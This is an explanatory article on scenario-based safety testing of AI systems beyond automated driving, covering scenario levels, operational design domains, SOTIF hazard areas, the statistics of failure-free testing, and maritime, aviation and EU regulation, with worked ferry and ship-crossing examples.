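# Scenario-based testing of safety-critical AI systems beyond automated driving

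## What scenario-based testing is

Scenario-based testing is a method of checking whether an AI system or component, called the system under test, behaves safely. Testers place it in specified situations, chosen to represent the conditions it will meet in use, and judge what it does in each. Most of the method's current vocabulary comes from engineers working on automated road vehicles, but others now use the method for ships, trains and mobile robots.

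### Scenes, scenarios and test cases

A scene is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment: the fixed surroundings, the weather and light, the moving objects, and the relationships among them. A scene at sea might include two vessels with their positions and speeds, a buoy and a fog bank. The definition comes from work on automated driving by Ulbrich and colleagues in 2015. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it for ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, where ISO (2022) adds that only a simulation can contain a complete scene. On real water, sensors capture only part of the scene and may get that part wrong.

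A scenario is a sequence of scenes that starts from an initial scene and develops over time through actions and events. A helmsman turning the rudder is an action because an actor performs it, while a fog bank closing in is an event because no actor does. A scenario can also include goals for the system ("hold the planned route") and values ("protect people before cargo").

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34505, 2025) lists what must be added to a scenario to make it a test case: inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results with pass or fail criteria, all for a particular test objective. For example, the scenario "two ships meet on crossing courses" becomes a test case with the addition of a named simulator and the requirement that the ships stay at least 100 metres apart. A second test case can use the same scenario to check whether the ship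 obeyed COLREG, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, for example open water, moderate wind and visibility above a stated distance. A scenario adds actors and their behaviour to such conditions.

With these terms in hand, the work runs in five steps:

1. Describe the operating conditions, both those the designers had in mind and those at the place of use.
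2. Derive scenarios from those conditions, using rules, hazard analyses, accident reports or recorded traffic.
3. Select concrete scenarios, since a single description usually stands for far more variants than anyone can run.
4. Run the selected scenarios, in simulation or in the field, and judge the system's behaviour in each.
5. Measure coverage: how much of the range of operating conditions the tests reached, and in what proportions.

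In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) treat writing safety requirements as a separate step, alongside deriving scenarios, and use the results in an argument that the system is safe. The separate step matters because a test run can be judged a pass or a fail only against a requirement set beforehand. They also expect the whole cycle to repeat after deployment, because new kinds of vehicle appear, rules change, and people change their behaviour once automated vehicles are around them.

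### One scenario at three levels

Menzel and colleagues proposed in 2018 that developers write the same scenario at three levels of abstraction. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, sometimes with probabilities attached. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and a simulator can run the scenario only at this level.

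*A Practical Methodology for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Nakashima, 2024) works through an example with two ships on crossing courses. An autonomous ship is crossing a calm ocean when another vessel appears suddenly, because the sensors could not detect it earlier, and the two come close. Under COLREG Rule 15, the autonomous ship has to give way.

In the logical scenario, Nakashima varied the other ship's speed from 8 to 12 knots and an angle from 67.5 to 168.75 degrees, with the collision point fixed one nautical mile ahead of the autonomous ship. Nakashima describes the angle both as a relative heading and as a detection position. It is probably a relative heading, because two ships whose headings differ by 168.75 degrees meet nearly head-on but still cross, whereas a ship detected at 168.75 degrees would be almost straight behind and overtaking. A logical scenario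 has to define each parameter precisely enough that a second engineer would build the same encounter from it.

The table below keeps Nakashima's two ranges and adds three more parameters, with values invented for illustration.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous ship's speed | 8–14 knots | 12 knots |
| Other ship's speed | 8–12 knots | 10 knots |
| Angle between the two headings | 67.5–168.75 degrees | 90 degrees |
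| Autonomous ship's distance to the collision point | 1–3 nautical miles | 2 nautical miles |
| Visibility | 0.5–10 nautical miles | 2 nautical miles |
| Other ship's bearing and distance at the start | follow from the speeds, angle and distance above | 40 degrees to starboard, 2.6 nautical miles |

In the concrete scenario, both ships reach the collision point after ten minutes if neither changes course or speed. A system that relied on cameras alone could not see the other ship for the first two minutes and twenty seconds, which would leave it more than seven minutes to act. If visibility were lowered to half a nautical mile, it would have less than two minutes, even though the functional scenario would be the same.

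Neurohr and colleagues express this mathematically. A logical scenario has parameters α₁, …, αₙ with ranges V₁, …, Vₙ, and a concrete scenario is one point in the space V₁ × … × Vₙ. The developer may add constraints between parameters, as in the last row of the table, and probability distributions over the ranges. The space grows quickly. Ten values for each of the five free parameters in the table already make 100,000 concrete scenarios.

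Nakashima ran 200 encounters from the two-parameter version. An encounter passed if the lower end of the 99.5 percent confidence interval for the ships' separation was at least 100 metres. The ships kept clear of each other across most of the parameter space, but the margin shrank where the other vessel was fast and the angle was small. After Nakashima added a slight error to the perceived angle, several encounters below 90 degrees failed. Nakashima suggests treating such encounters as outside the ODD and covering them with a fallback such as human supervision. The case study left out weather, shallow water and all other obstacles, so it provides little evidence of how safe any real ship is. It does show that a single run labelled "crossing, give way" would have been a poor guide to the rest of the parameter space.

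Researchers don't fully agree on how to use the three terms. Neurohr and colleagues point out that the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 brought logical scenarios into the test phase, whereas Menzel's group wanted concrete ones. Some researchers also add a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, describe abstract scenarios as formal, machine-readable statements that constrain only what matters. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still builds on Menzel's three levels and treats the abstract scenario as a machine-readable version of the functional one.

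### Hazards without a fault

Safety engineering has traditionally concentrated on malfunctions. For cars, the standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm that a system can cause even when every part works as built. The system may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly, cope badly with a small change in sensor input, or make a decision that people nearby did not expect. ISO says these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

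ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the usual numbering of these areas.

| | Safe (not hazardous) | Unsafe (hazardous) |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

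The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. If a ship's detector misses white hulls against low sun and nobody has noticed, that scenario is in area 3. When a simulation run exposes the weakness, the scenario moves to area 2. It moves to area 1 once the developers have brought the hazard under control, either by retraining the detector or by forbidding autonomous operation in those conditions. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the first move to hazard identification and the second to hazard mitigation.

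The areas call for different kinds of testing. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, apply the scheme to robots, assigning area 2 to verification and area 3 to validation. Verification tests known hazards to find the boundary where the system stops failing. Validation looks for situations the engineers never tested. Even a long catalogue of known scenarios does little to address area 3. Any statement about the size of area 3 is an estimate, because nobody can count the scenarios in it.

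Hodge and colleagues also distinguish critical scenarios from edge cases, which people often confuse. A critical scenario involves a safety risk, while an edge case is a rare scenario at the boundary of the ODD and may be harmless.

A triggering condition is a circumstance, or a combination of circumstances, that turns a latent weakness into dangerous behaviour although no part of the system has broken. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical crewless ship that loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous operation, as its designers intended. Its collision-avoidance system combines cameras, lidar, radar and echo-sounders. Rain and a build-up of salt impair the cameras, the system passes on wrong information, and the ship hits another vessel, whose crew had expected the crewless ship to follow COLREG. The salt is the triggering condition, and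 the weakness it activates, which ISO calls a functional insufficiency, is the system's inability to recognise a vessel from degraded images.

Distinguishing between the two helps in fixing the problem. The shipowner can clean the lenses, the developer can train the system on degraded images, and the operator can keep the ship in port when spray is heavy. Each fix needs different tests afterwards.

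Triggering conditions can be ordinary, and they often arise from a combination of elements. Hodge and colleagues note that an obstacle in a robot's path may be dangerous only when other obstacles are in particular places. ISO also counts foreseeable misuse as a possible trigger, so the scenario set should include a crew switching on an ocean autopilot inside a harbour.

### How it differs from other tests

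Developers of machine-learning models usually begin by measuring accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a fixed set of labelled images. Hodge and colleagues object that such averages hide local failures. A detector could be right on 99 percent of all images and still miss one ship for a full minute because its errors occur mostly in the same lighting. Stored images also stay the same whatever the system does, whereas in a scenario a late turn changes every scene that follows.

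Component tests examine one part at a time, such as the camera or the route planner. They are cheaper than tests of the whole system and make the cause of a failure easier to find, but parts that pass separately can fail together, for instance when the planner is designed for fresher position data than the sensors deliver. ISO 21448 calls for both, with separate clauses on verifying sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system.

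Developers can also assess safety by operating the system for a long time and counting accidents. Neurohr and Möhlmann estimate that an automated car would have to drive several hundred million kilometres to show that it is safer than a human driver. Without further arguments, the developer would also have to start again after every modification. Scenario-based testing avoids long uneventful stretches because testers decide what happens. However, accident counts from real operation already reflect how often different situations occur, while scenario results cannot be converted into an accident rate until someone establishes how often each scenario occurs in use.

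The testing specialist Cem Kaner coined the phrase "scenario testing" for ordinary software development in about 2003. He meant a credible, fairly complex story about somebody using a program, which a human tester follows with some freedom instead of ticking off scripted steps. Scenario-based testing of safety-critical AI shares little with this beyond the name, because its testers need exact parameters that a machine can vary thousands of times and another laboratory can reproduce.

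### Where the method came from

Aviation engineers used a comparable method before the automotive work began. Airborne collision avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers assessed these systems on large numbers of simulated encounters drawn from models of air traffic.

Today's process and vocabulary came from road-vehicle research, especially the PEGASUS and ENABLE-S3 projects, on which Neurohr and colleagues based their framework. ISO then published the vocabulary, ISO 34501, in October 2022 as part of its *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022). ISO 34502, from the same year, sets out a framework for safety evaluation. ISO 34503 (2023) covers how to specify an ODD, and ISO 34504 (2024) covers how to categorize scenarios. The latest part, ISO 34505 (June 2025), covers how to evaluate scenarios and extend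 them into test cases.

All of these documents are about road vehicles, and ISO 21448 covers only those in series production. A shipbuilder or robot maker can borrow their concepts but cannot claim compliance in the way a car maker can. In 2024 Nakashima found no standard, regulation or guideline from which developers of autonomous ships could extract test scenarios. Maritime researchers are developing methods anyway, and *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) proposes a way to generate dangerous encounters from recorded ship tracks.

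## Why the method is spreading to other AI systems

Developers of ships, drones and robots are adopting scenario-based testing because their older tests are no longer sufficient. AI systems differ from earlier machines in four ways, each of which undermines a different older test. Nobody can list all the conditions they may operate in, they learn their behaviour from data, they can cause harm even when every part works, and the situations in which they do so are rare.

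### Surroundings that nobody can list

Engineers have traditionally tested safety-related software by writing down what it must do in each situation and running at least one test per requirement. This works well for a level-crossing barrier. If ten on-off signals control the barrier, engineers can check all 1,024 combinations.

WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, a 2023 report from an engineering department of the University of Warwick, gives examples of transport where written rules are enough, such as a train on a line with few track changes, an aircraft in clear skies, and a ship crossing an open ocean. Rules are no longer enough once weather and other people affect the system. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) calls such surroundings an open context. A harbour ferry,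 for instance, meets kayaks, dredgers, swimmers and glare in combinations that no one has written rules for.

Requirement tests are still useful for the ferry, which must stop when its operator orders it to. But passing them all doesn't show that the ferry can handle every situation, because the requirements don't cover them all. Human crews have always worked in open surroundings too, but regulators could rely on their ability to notice when a new situation resembles an old one. WMG points out that a computer has this ability only if someone programmed it in or the computer learned it in training.

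Scenario-based testing can't be exhaustive, because nobody can list every scenario. WMG concluded that no approval process could run them all, even in simulation, and that assessors should therefore also audit how the developer works. The advantage of scenarios is that testers can sample from the parameter ranges of a logical scenario and then report which parts of those ranges they tested.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

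Developers of conventional software measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. A branch that no test has run may contain an undetected mistake. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets stricter coverage targets for software whose failure would have worse consequences.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program multiplies and adds numbers in much the same order for every image, so a single image runs nearly all of the code. The network distinguishes a ship from a wave using millions of numerical weights learned in training, and no branch of the code corresponds to "white hull against low sun". A test suite can therefore reach 100 percent coverage without containing any difficult images. Code coverage still works for the ordinary software around the network.

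Machine learning also leaves testers with less detailed specifications to test against. Developers teach a system to recognize a ship at dusk by supplying examples rather than specifying how the ship looks. Stettinger and colleagues note that, as a result, machine-learning systems often have poor requirements and unclear specifications.

A description of the operating conditions, or operational design domain (ODD), fills part of this gap. Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation developers have to define an ODD for the machine-learning part of a system and use it to guide how they select, collect and prepare data. Testers can derive scenarios from the same ODD and check whether the trained system works in the conditions its training data were supposed to represent.

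Scenario-based testing is also useful for systems that don't use machine learning. Engineers tested airborne collision avoidance systems that followed written rules on simulated encounters, because air traffic varies and dangerous encounters are rare.

### Harm without a broken part

Reliability engineers estimate how often each part breaks and trace what happens next. This analysis misses the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, which can arise without any part breaking. For example, an autonomous ship can hit something even though its sensors, computer and rudder all work as built. Developers of machine-learning systems can measure average accuracy instead, but an average doesn't show whether the errors cluster.

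Two detectors with the same 99 percent accuracy can differ in how likely they are to cause a collision. Suppose each examines ten images a second and misses a nearby boat in 1 percent of them. If one detector's misses are independent of each other, its chance of missing the boat in thirty successive images, or three seconds, is 0.01³⁰, which is effectively zero. If the other's misses all have the same cause, such as low sun on wet paint, it may miss the boat in every image for as long as the glare lasts, so only this detector is likely to cause a collision.

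Testers can use a scenario to tell the two detectors apart because they set the angle of the sun and follow the whole encounter. Tests with deliberately broken parts are still necessary because cameras and radio links do fail.

### Danger that is rare

A developer could avoid all these problems by operating the system for a long time and counting dangerous failures. Whether this is practical depends on how rare the failures have to be.

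Assume that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The developer wants to show that λ is below some limit p. If λ were as high as p, a test of T hours would still pass without a failure with probability e^(−pT). A failure-free test supports the claim with 95 percent confidence once this probability is no more than 0.05:

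e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, and therefore T ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to four limits.

| Limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running nonstop | Time for 100 units running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
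| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Real projects would take longer because ships don't sail nonstop. Fifty ships that each spend 6,000 hours a year at sea would take a century to collect 30 million hours. A single failure during the test also raises the required hours from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 47 million in this example. The test hours must also resemble the intended use, because a quiet ocean crossing provides little evidence of how safely the system enters a harbour.

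Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the argument well known for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

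Scenarios can shorten testing because most operating hours are uneventful. Suppose a ship meets one kind of sudden close encounter once in 10,000 hours. Thirty million hours then contain about 3,000 such encounters, and only those provide evidence about this danger. A simulator can run 3,000 of them in days. If the ship handles them all, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, or less than once in ten million hours.

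The shortcut works only if testers know how often the encounter occurs. If it actually occurs once in 1,000 hours, the same 3,000 passes support a limit of only one failure in a million hours. The simulated encounters must also vary as real ones do, and the simulator must accurately reproduce how the ship and its sensors respond. The calculation covers only one kind of danger, whereas thirty million real hours would also have exposed the ship to dangers that nobody had thought of.

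### Who has extended the method

WMG made the most explicit case for a common framework across land, air and sea. The work began with an event for about 100 people in March 2022 and continued with ten working-party meetings. More than 30 organisations took part, including Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and the ship classification society Lloyd's Register. They concluded that every automated transport system needs the same seven steps: create scenarios, write them in a common format, store them in a library, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results and decide whether the system is safe.

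The framework ties each step to the ODD. If the ODD includes rain, the library needs scenarios with rain, the simulator has to reproduce the effect of rain on the sensors, and the coverage figure has to include rain as a condition to test.

WMG also divides the safety argument into a system safety case and an operational safety case. The first is the argument that the system is safe within its ODD, and it stays valid until someone modifies the system. Each new place where the system operates needs its own operational safety case, to show that the system is safe there. A vessel approved for docking in Plymouth could therefore keep its system safety case in Singapore, but its operator would have to show that conditions there fall within the ODD, or that the vessel can deal safely with those that don't.

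The 2023 report is good evidence that practitioners in the three sectors recognise the same problems. The evidence that one framework solves them is weaker, because the proposal came out of discussions and WMG reports no trial in which a ship, a drone and a car went through the common process.

In 2024 WMG, University of Warwick, published a follow-up with the same title. It describes the ODD concept as widely adopted in aviation and shipping. The clearest example is BSI Flex 1904, a British Standards Institution (BSI) list of terms for describing the operating conditions of new kinds of aircraft. BSI modelled it on a 2020 document for road vehicles.

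The evidence for shipping consisted mainly of workshops in Tokyo and Singapore. WMG still listed standards for describing maritime operating conditions and ship behaviour among its next steps, and said the work as a whole was at an early stage. By 2024, then, a way of describing operating conditions had spread further than scenario-based testing.

Stettinger and colleagues proposed using operational design domains (ODDs) and scenario databases beyond transport, for all AI systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. An ODD specifies where a system is designed to work but not what it should do there, so they pair it with "behaviour competencies", measurable things the system must be able to do. For a ship, these might include giving way and holding position.

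The process has six steps. The developer specifies the conditions and competencies, plans disturbances and faults, prepares scenarios and data, runs the system, calculates the metrics and builds the argument. Every scenario and data set must carry labels stating which conditions and competencies it covers, because otherwise nobody could calculate what fraction of the possible combinations the tests had reached.

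Stettinger and colleagues also try to quantify the risk that remains when a system goes into use. They define it as the target operational domain, meaning the conditions at the place of use, minus the part of the ODD that the tests covered. If a ferry will sail in fog but was tested only in clear air, the difference is fog. This is useful as a list of untested conditions but hard to accept as a measure of risk, because the difference is the same whether fog occurs on one day a year or a hundred, and whether an untested condition could cause minor damage or sink the ferry.

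They acknowledge that extending the method to all high-risk AI is challenging, because each new field has its own conditions to describe, and they don't work through any case outside transport. Their proposal also isn't independent support for WMG's, since Khastgir works at WMG and is the named contact for its 2023 report.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators outside road transport have been readier to ask for a description of operating conditions than for a set of scenarios.

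#### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, announced its first code for autonomous ships on 21 May 2026. IMO (2026) describes the code as goal-based, meaning it sets safety outcomes and leaves the technical solutions open. The code applies to cargo ships and has been in effect on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026).

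*IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version of the MASS Code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO intends to gather experience until then. *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported that IMO expected a working group to start developing the experience-gathering phase in December 2026.

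IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* recommends defining operating conditions at two levels. The ship as a whole should have an "operational envelope", which sets out its capabilities and limits, and each autonomous system on board should have its own ODD. If fog takes a camera system outside its ODD but the ship can still navigate safely by radar, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance.

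The main text says that testing should include "detailed simulation" along with tests of components, their integration and the complete system. A more cautious annex on approval recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial, but says that simulation should not replace full-scale testing. The developer's test plan should consider high-risk functions, boundary conditions, unexpected inputs and fallback states.

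All of these are suited to scenario-based testing, but the code does not include a catalogue of scenarios, a minimum number of tests or a measure of coverage. The general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and each developer agrees the detailed criteria with the authorities of the country where the ship is registered. Two developers could therefore submit very different evidence for similar ships.

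The insistence on full-scale trials is sensible, because nobody can check the simulator without them, but trials alone cannot show that dangerous failures are rare. By the rule of three, 300 hours at sea without a dangerous failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one per 100 hours. Evidence about rare dangers will therefore have to come largely from simulation, and the code gives little guidance on that.

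#### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed guidance on machine learning before the AI Act became law. EASA built it around "learning assurance", which does for trained systems what established development checks do for conventional software. EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, known as the operational design domain (ODD), and sets objectives for how well the data cover them. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) found that EASA specified some properties of an ODD but gave developers no format or method for writing one.

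EASA's successor to this guidance, a proposal called NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

In a 2026 paper for national aviation authorities, EASA summarised the evidence it expects. Applicants must show that an AI system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", using verification, validation, robustness testing and performance monitoring. Scenarios are a natural way to produce such evidence, particularly for robustness, but the summary doesn't require them.

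#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk systems are either safety components in regulated products, such as lifts, or AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment. Stettinger and colleagues observe that the draft Act set requirements but left technical methods to European standards, and the adopted Act does the same. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit the intended purpose, but it doesn't mention scenarios or simulation.

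Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Makers of aircraft, trains and ship equipment will meet the Act's requirements mainly through their own sectors' rules, such as those EASA has proposed, because existing approval laws still govern these products.

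### What carries over from roads

Shipping, rail and farming lack much of what made the method workable for cars. A car maker can spread the cost of a scenario library and a good simulator over hundreds of thousands of identical vehicles. A shipyard may build only three sister ships before changing the hull design. Ships with the new hull turn and stop differently, so the old test results don't automatically apply to them.

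Data are scarcer as well. Large ships broadcast their position and speed, but many small boats carry no transmitter, and a recorded track doesn't show what the crew could see. Many near misses go unrecorded. In aviation, by contrast, companies already share reports of near misses through regulators or independent agencies, and WMG recommends that land and sea transport do the same.

The rules are also vaguer. COLREG requires a ship to take avoiding action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", but it doesn't specify a time or distance for doing so. The 100-metre limit in Nakashima's case study has no counterpart in COLREG. A robot weeding a private field has no traffic rules to follow.

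WMG's answer is that the process carries over while the content has to be new. Its comparison of the three transport sectors includes these examples:

| Common to land, air and sea | Specific to each sector |
|---|---|
| The method for defining an ODD | The detailed terms in the definition |
| The process for turning traffic rules into machine-readable form | The rules themselves |
| The method for deciding what is safe enough | The threshold, which depends on the use and on the risk people accept |
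| The process for qualifying a simulator | How closely its output must match reality |

BSI began work on its aviation terms in July 2023 and was able to publish a first version the following year, partly because it could start from the road document. Experience in shipping suggests that the process also needs some changes for a new field. A ship carries many autonomous systems with different limits, so IMO added the operational envelope to describe what the ship can do when one of them stops working.

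The answer also gives little indication of how much the missing content matters. A developer could follow all seven steps with forty scenarios written from memory and learn very little about the ship. This problem is harder to fix for small fleets. They need scenarios more than large fleets do, because they will never collect enough operating hours, but they also produce fewer records of how often each scenario occurs. In sectors with small fleets, scenario tests can still find failures that developers would otherwise miss, but they provide a much weaker basis for claiming that the system fails less than once in ten million hours.

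### Where the method fits badly

Some systems are too simple to need scenario-based testing. For a level-crossing barrier with ten signals, for example, engineers can test every combination or prove mathematically that the logic is correct. A scenario library would add expense and miss combinations that exhaustive testing covers.

Developers can test other systems by operating them. For example, people might tolerate one failure per 1,000 hours from a slow indoor robot if a failure means bumping gently into a chair. One such robot can collect the necessary 3,000 hours in four months, and ten can do so in under two weeks. Real operation then measures the failure rate more directly than simulation does, provided that the conditions are representative and a failure during the test does no serious harm.

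The method also adds little when a system's output doesn't affect the rest of the test. A program that sorts stored photographs of railway track into "cracked" and "sound" doesn't influence which photograph comes next. Its developers need test images from every relevant kind of light, weather and rail, with separate results for each, but they don't need actors and events that unfold over time. If the same program controls an inspection train that slows down when the program detects a possible crack, its output affects the images it receives next, and scenarios become useful.

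Some harm appears only across many cases. A recruitment system may make decisions that each look defensible and still reject one group far more often than another. No single scenario shows this failure, so testers find it by comparing rejection rates over thousands of applications. The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so this limitation matters for the proposal by Stettinger and colleagues. Their process allows for fairness metrics and data sets alongside scenarios, and testers would have to rely mainly on those for such a system.

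Systems without a stated purpose or limits are also difficult to test with scenarios, because testers cannot choose parameter ranges until they know what the system is for. A general-purpose chatbot, for instance, accepts almost any request. Testers can still write scenarios for software without physical surroundings, but its developers first have to narrow its use, for example to booking hospital appointments.

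Even when a system's purpose is clear, it is harder to test if it keeps learning during operation, because it may behave differently a month after passing the tests. The operator then has to either stop the system from learning between test campaigns or repeat enough of the scenarios after each change to show that the earlier results still hold.

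## Describing the operating conditions

Engineers usually write an operational design domain (ODD) as a table. Each row names a condition, such as wind or the kinds of vessel nearby, and gives the values for which the system must work. Developers use the table to choose training data, testers use it to derive scenarios, and operators use it to decide whether the system may run on a given day, so a mistake in the table affects training, testing and operation.

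### Writing the table

The first step is to choose a taxonomy, a hierarchical list of the attributes that could matter. The road standard ISO 34503 has three top categories: scenery (whatever stays in place), environmental conditions (weather, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (whatever moves, including the system itself). Werner kept all three for aviation, arguing that one detailed list could never suit uses as different as air traffic control and aircraft maintenance.

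The next step is to fill in the attributes, which Werner begins with a concept of operations, a plain description of who will use the system, for what, and in which typical situations, including some beyond its limits. Werner then uses existing standards and subject experts to add what the description leaves out. As a checklist, Werner suggests the six layers that road researchers use to describe a scene. For a harbour ferry, these might be the channel, the quays and bridges, temporary changes such as dredging, other craft, the weather, and digital information such as charts and position signals.

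Each attribute then gets either a range with a unit or a set of permitted values, and a qualifier that marks it as included or excluded. The table below gives an example for an invented ferry.

| Category | Attribute | Qualifier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Waterway | included | charted channel between two named piers |
| Scenery | Temporary works | excluded | dredging within 100 m of the route |
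| Environment | Visibility | included | 500 m or more |
| Environment | Wind | included | 0–12 m/s |
| Environment | Current | included | 0–1.5 knots |
| Environment | Low sun | excluded | under 10° above the horizon and within 20° of the ferry's heading |
| Moving objects | Other craft | included | motor vessels, sailing boats, kayaks |
| Dependency | Wind and current together | included | wind/12 + current/1.5 ≤ 1.5 |

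The last row, which is easy to forget, excludes only the eighth of the combinations of wind and current in which both are strong. Without it, the ODD would include a 12 m/s wind together with a 1.5-knot current, even if the ferry can hold its course against either but not both.

Software can check such rules. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the road taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. Their template rejects a number outside its permitted range. It has no default for which side of the road to drive on, so an engineer has to specify it. It can also express dependencies, such as requiring lanes to be wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes trucks. Such checks catch contradictions and missing values, but they can't establish whether 12 m/s is the right wind limit.

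The ferry's table doesn't mention swimmers, and whether the ferry may sail among them depends on the convention. Werner follows the road standard in assuming that an unlisted attribute doesn't affect the system, so the ferry may sail among swimmers, but its developer has to show later that they make no difference. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, recommend instead that whatever the table leaves out be treated as outside the ODD, so the ferry may not sail with swimmers in the water. Once the table lists an attribute, however, all its unlisted varieties are inside the ODD, so "kayaks" would include inflatable ones and ones without lights.

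Engineers call a definition of the operational design domain (ODD) restrictive if it excludes conditions that aren't listed and permissive if it includes them. OpenODD, a format from the automotive standards body ASAM, lets engineers choose between the two for the whole ODD or for individual attributes. The choice should appear at the top of the table, because otherwise two companies could read the same rows and test different things.

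### Comparing it with the place of use

Developers then compare the finished table with the target operational domain, the conditions at the place of use. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, ties the target operational domain to a defined location, while an ODD may be generic and fit several. It does so because parts of the safety case, such as a review of hazardous stretches of the route, make sense only for a particular location. HORIBA MIRA also wants a significant share of full-system tests to take place on the actual route.

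For the ferry, the comparison means checking the table against weather records and traffic counts, and going through it with someone who knows the harbour. Suppose visibility falls below 500 metres on twenty days a year. The developer can extend the ODD to fog and test the ferry in it, or the operator can cancel crossings on foggy days. Cancelling isn't enough if fog can arrive halfway across. The testers then need scenarios in which fog arrives mid-crossing, to check that the ferry detects it and reaches a safe state, even though fog is outside the ODD.

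WMG and the self-driving company Wayve have made this comparison the first step of a framework called OASISS, which assesses whether the data for training and testing an AI system are sufficient. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) gives the example of a car that isn't designed for snow but is meant to drive in London, where it occasionally snows. The assessors still check whether the data sets include snow.

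The second step is to check whether conditions occur about as often in the data as at the place of use, for instance whether the data match the local distribution of rainfall. In the third step, the developer may argue that the system is safe despite the gaps found in the first two steps.

WMG presented the framework to a United Nations working party on automated vehicles in autumn 2025. The announcement includes no results from a real data set, so it shows what the assessors intend to check but not how well the checks work. The first step can also miss conditions that are absent from the lists it starts from. For example, if neither the ODD nor the description of London includes wet leaves, this step will not reveal that the data contain none.

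### Fields and machines that change them

Felske and colleagues, two of whom work for the farm machinery maker CLAAS, added a fourth category, the process, to the three used to describe operating conditions for road vehicles. They added it because a combine harvester changes the field it works in, turning standing wheat into stubble, while a car leaves the road much the same.

 

An entry in this category has a starting state, a trigger and an end state. In the wheat example, the crop stands 40 to 60 centimetres high, the harvester passes, and stubble of 5 to 25 centimetres remains. Both states belong to the operational design domain (ODD), and the harvester may have standing wheat on one side and stubble on the other.

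They also adapted the content to farm work. Road layouts matter less, because a machine works within one field at no more than about 20 km/h and can stop quickly. The machine's width matters more, since a towed sprayer can be over 48 metres wide. Dust needs its own limit because the machines create it, and it blocks a camera's view much as fog does.

Felske and colleagues derive both the ODD and a set of logical scenarios from the intended use, then check each against the other. Their main example is an autonomous tractor tilling stubble fields. The first version of the ODD allowed any field in Europe, day or night, provided that no rain, snow or hail was falling. Six short scenarios were enough to expose several gaps:

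- A field in the Austrian foothills led them to limit the slope to 10 percent.
- A pedestrian crossing a white field in winter showed that they had excluded falling snow but not snow already on the ground.
- Dense fog in Denmark led to a minimum visibility of 50 metres.
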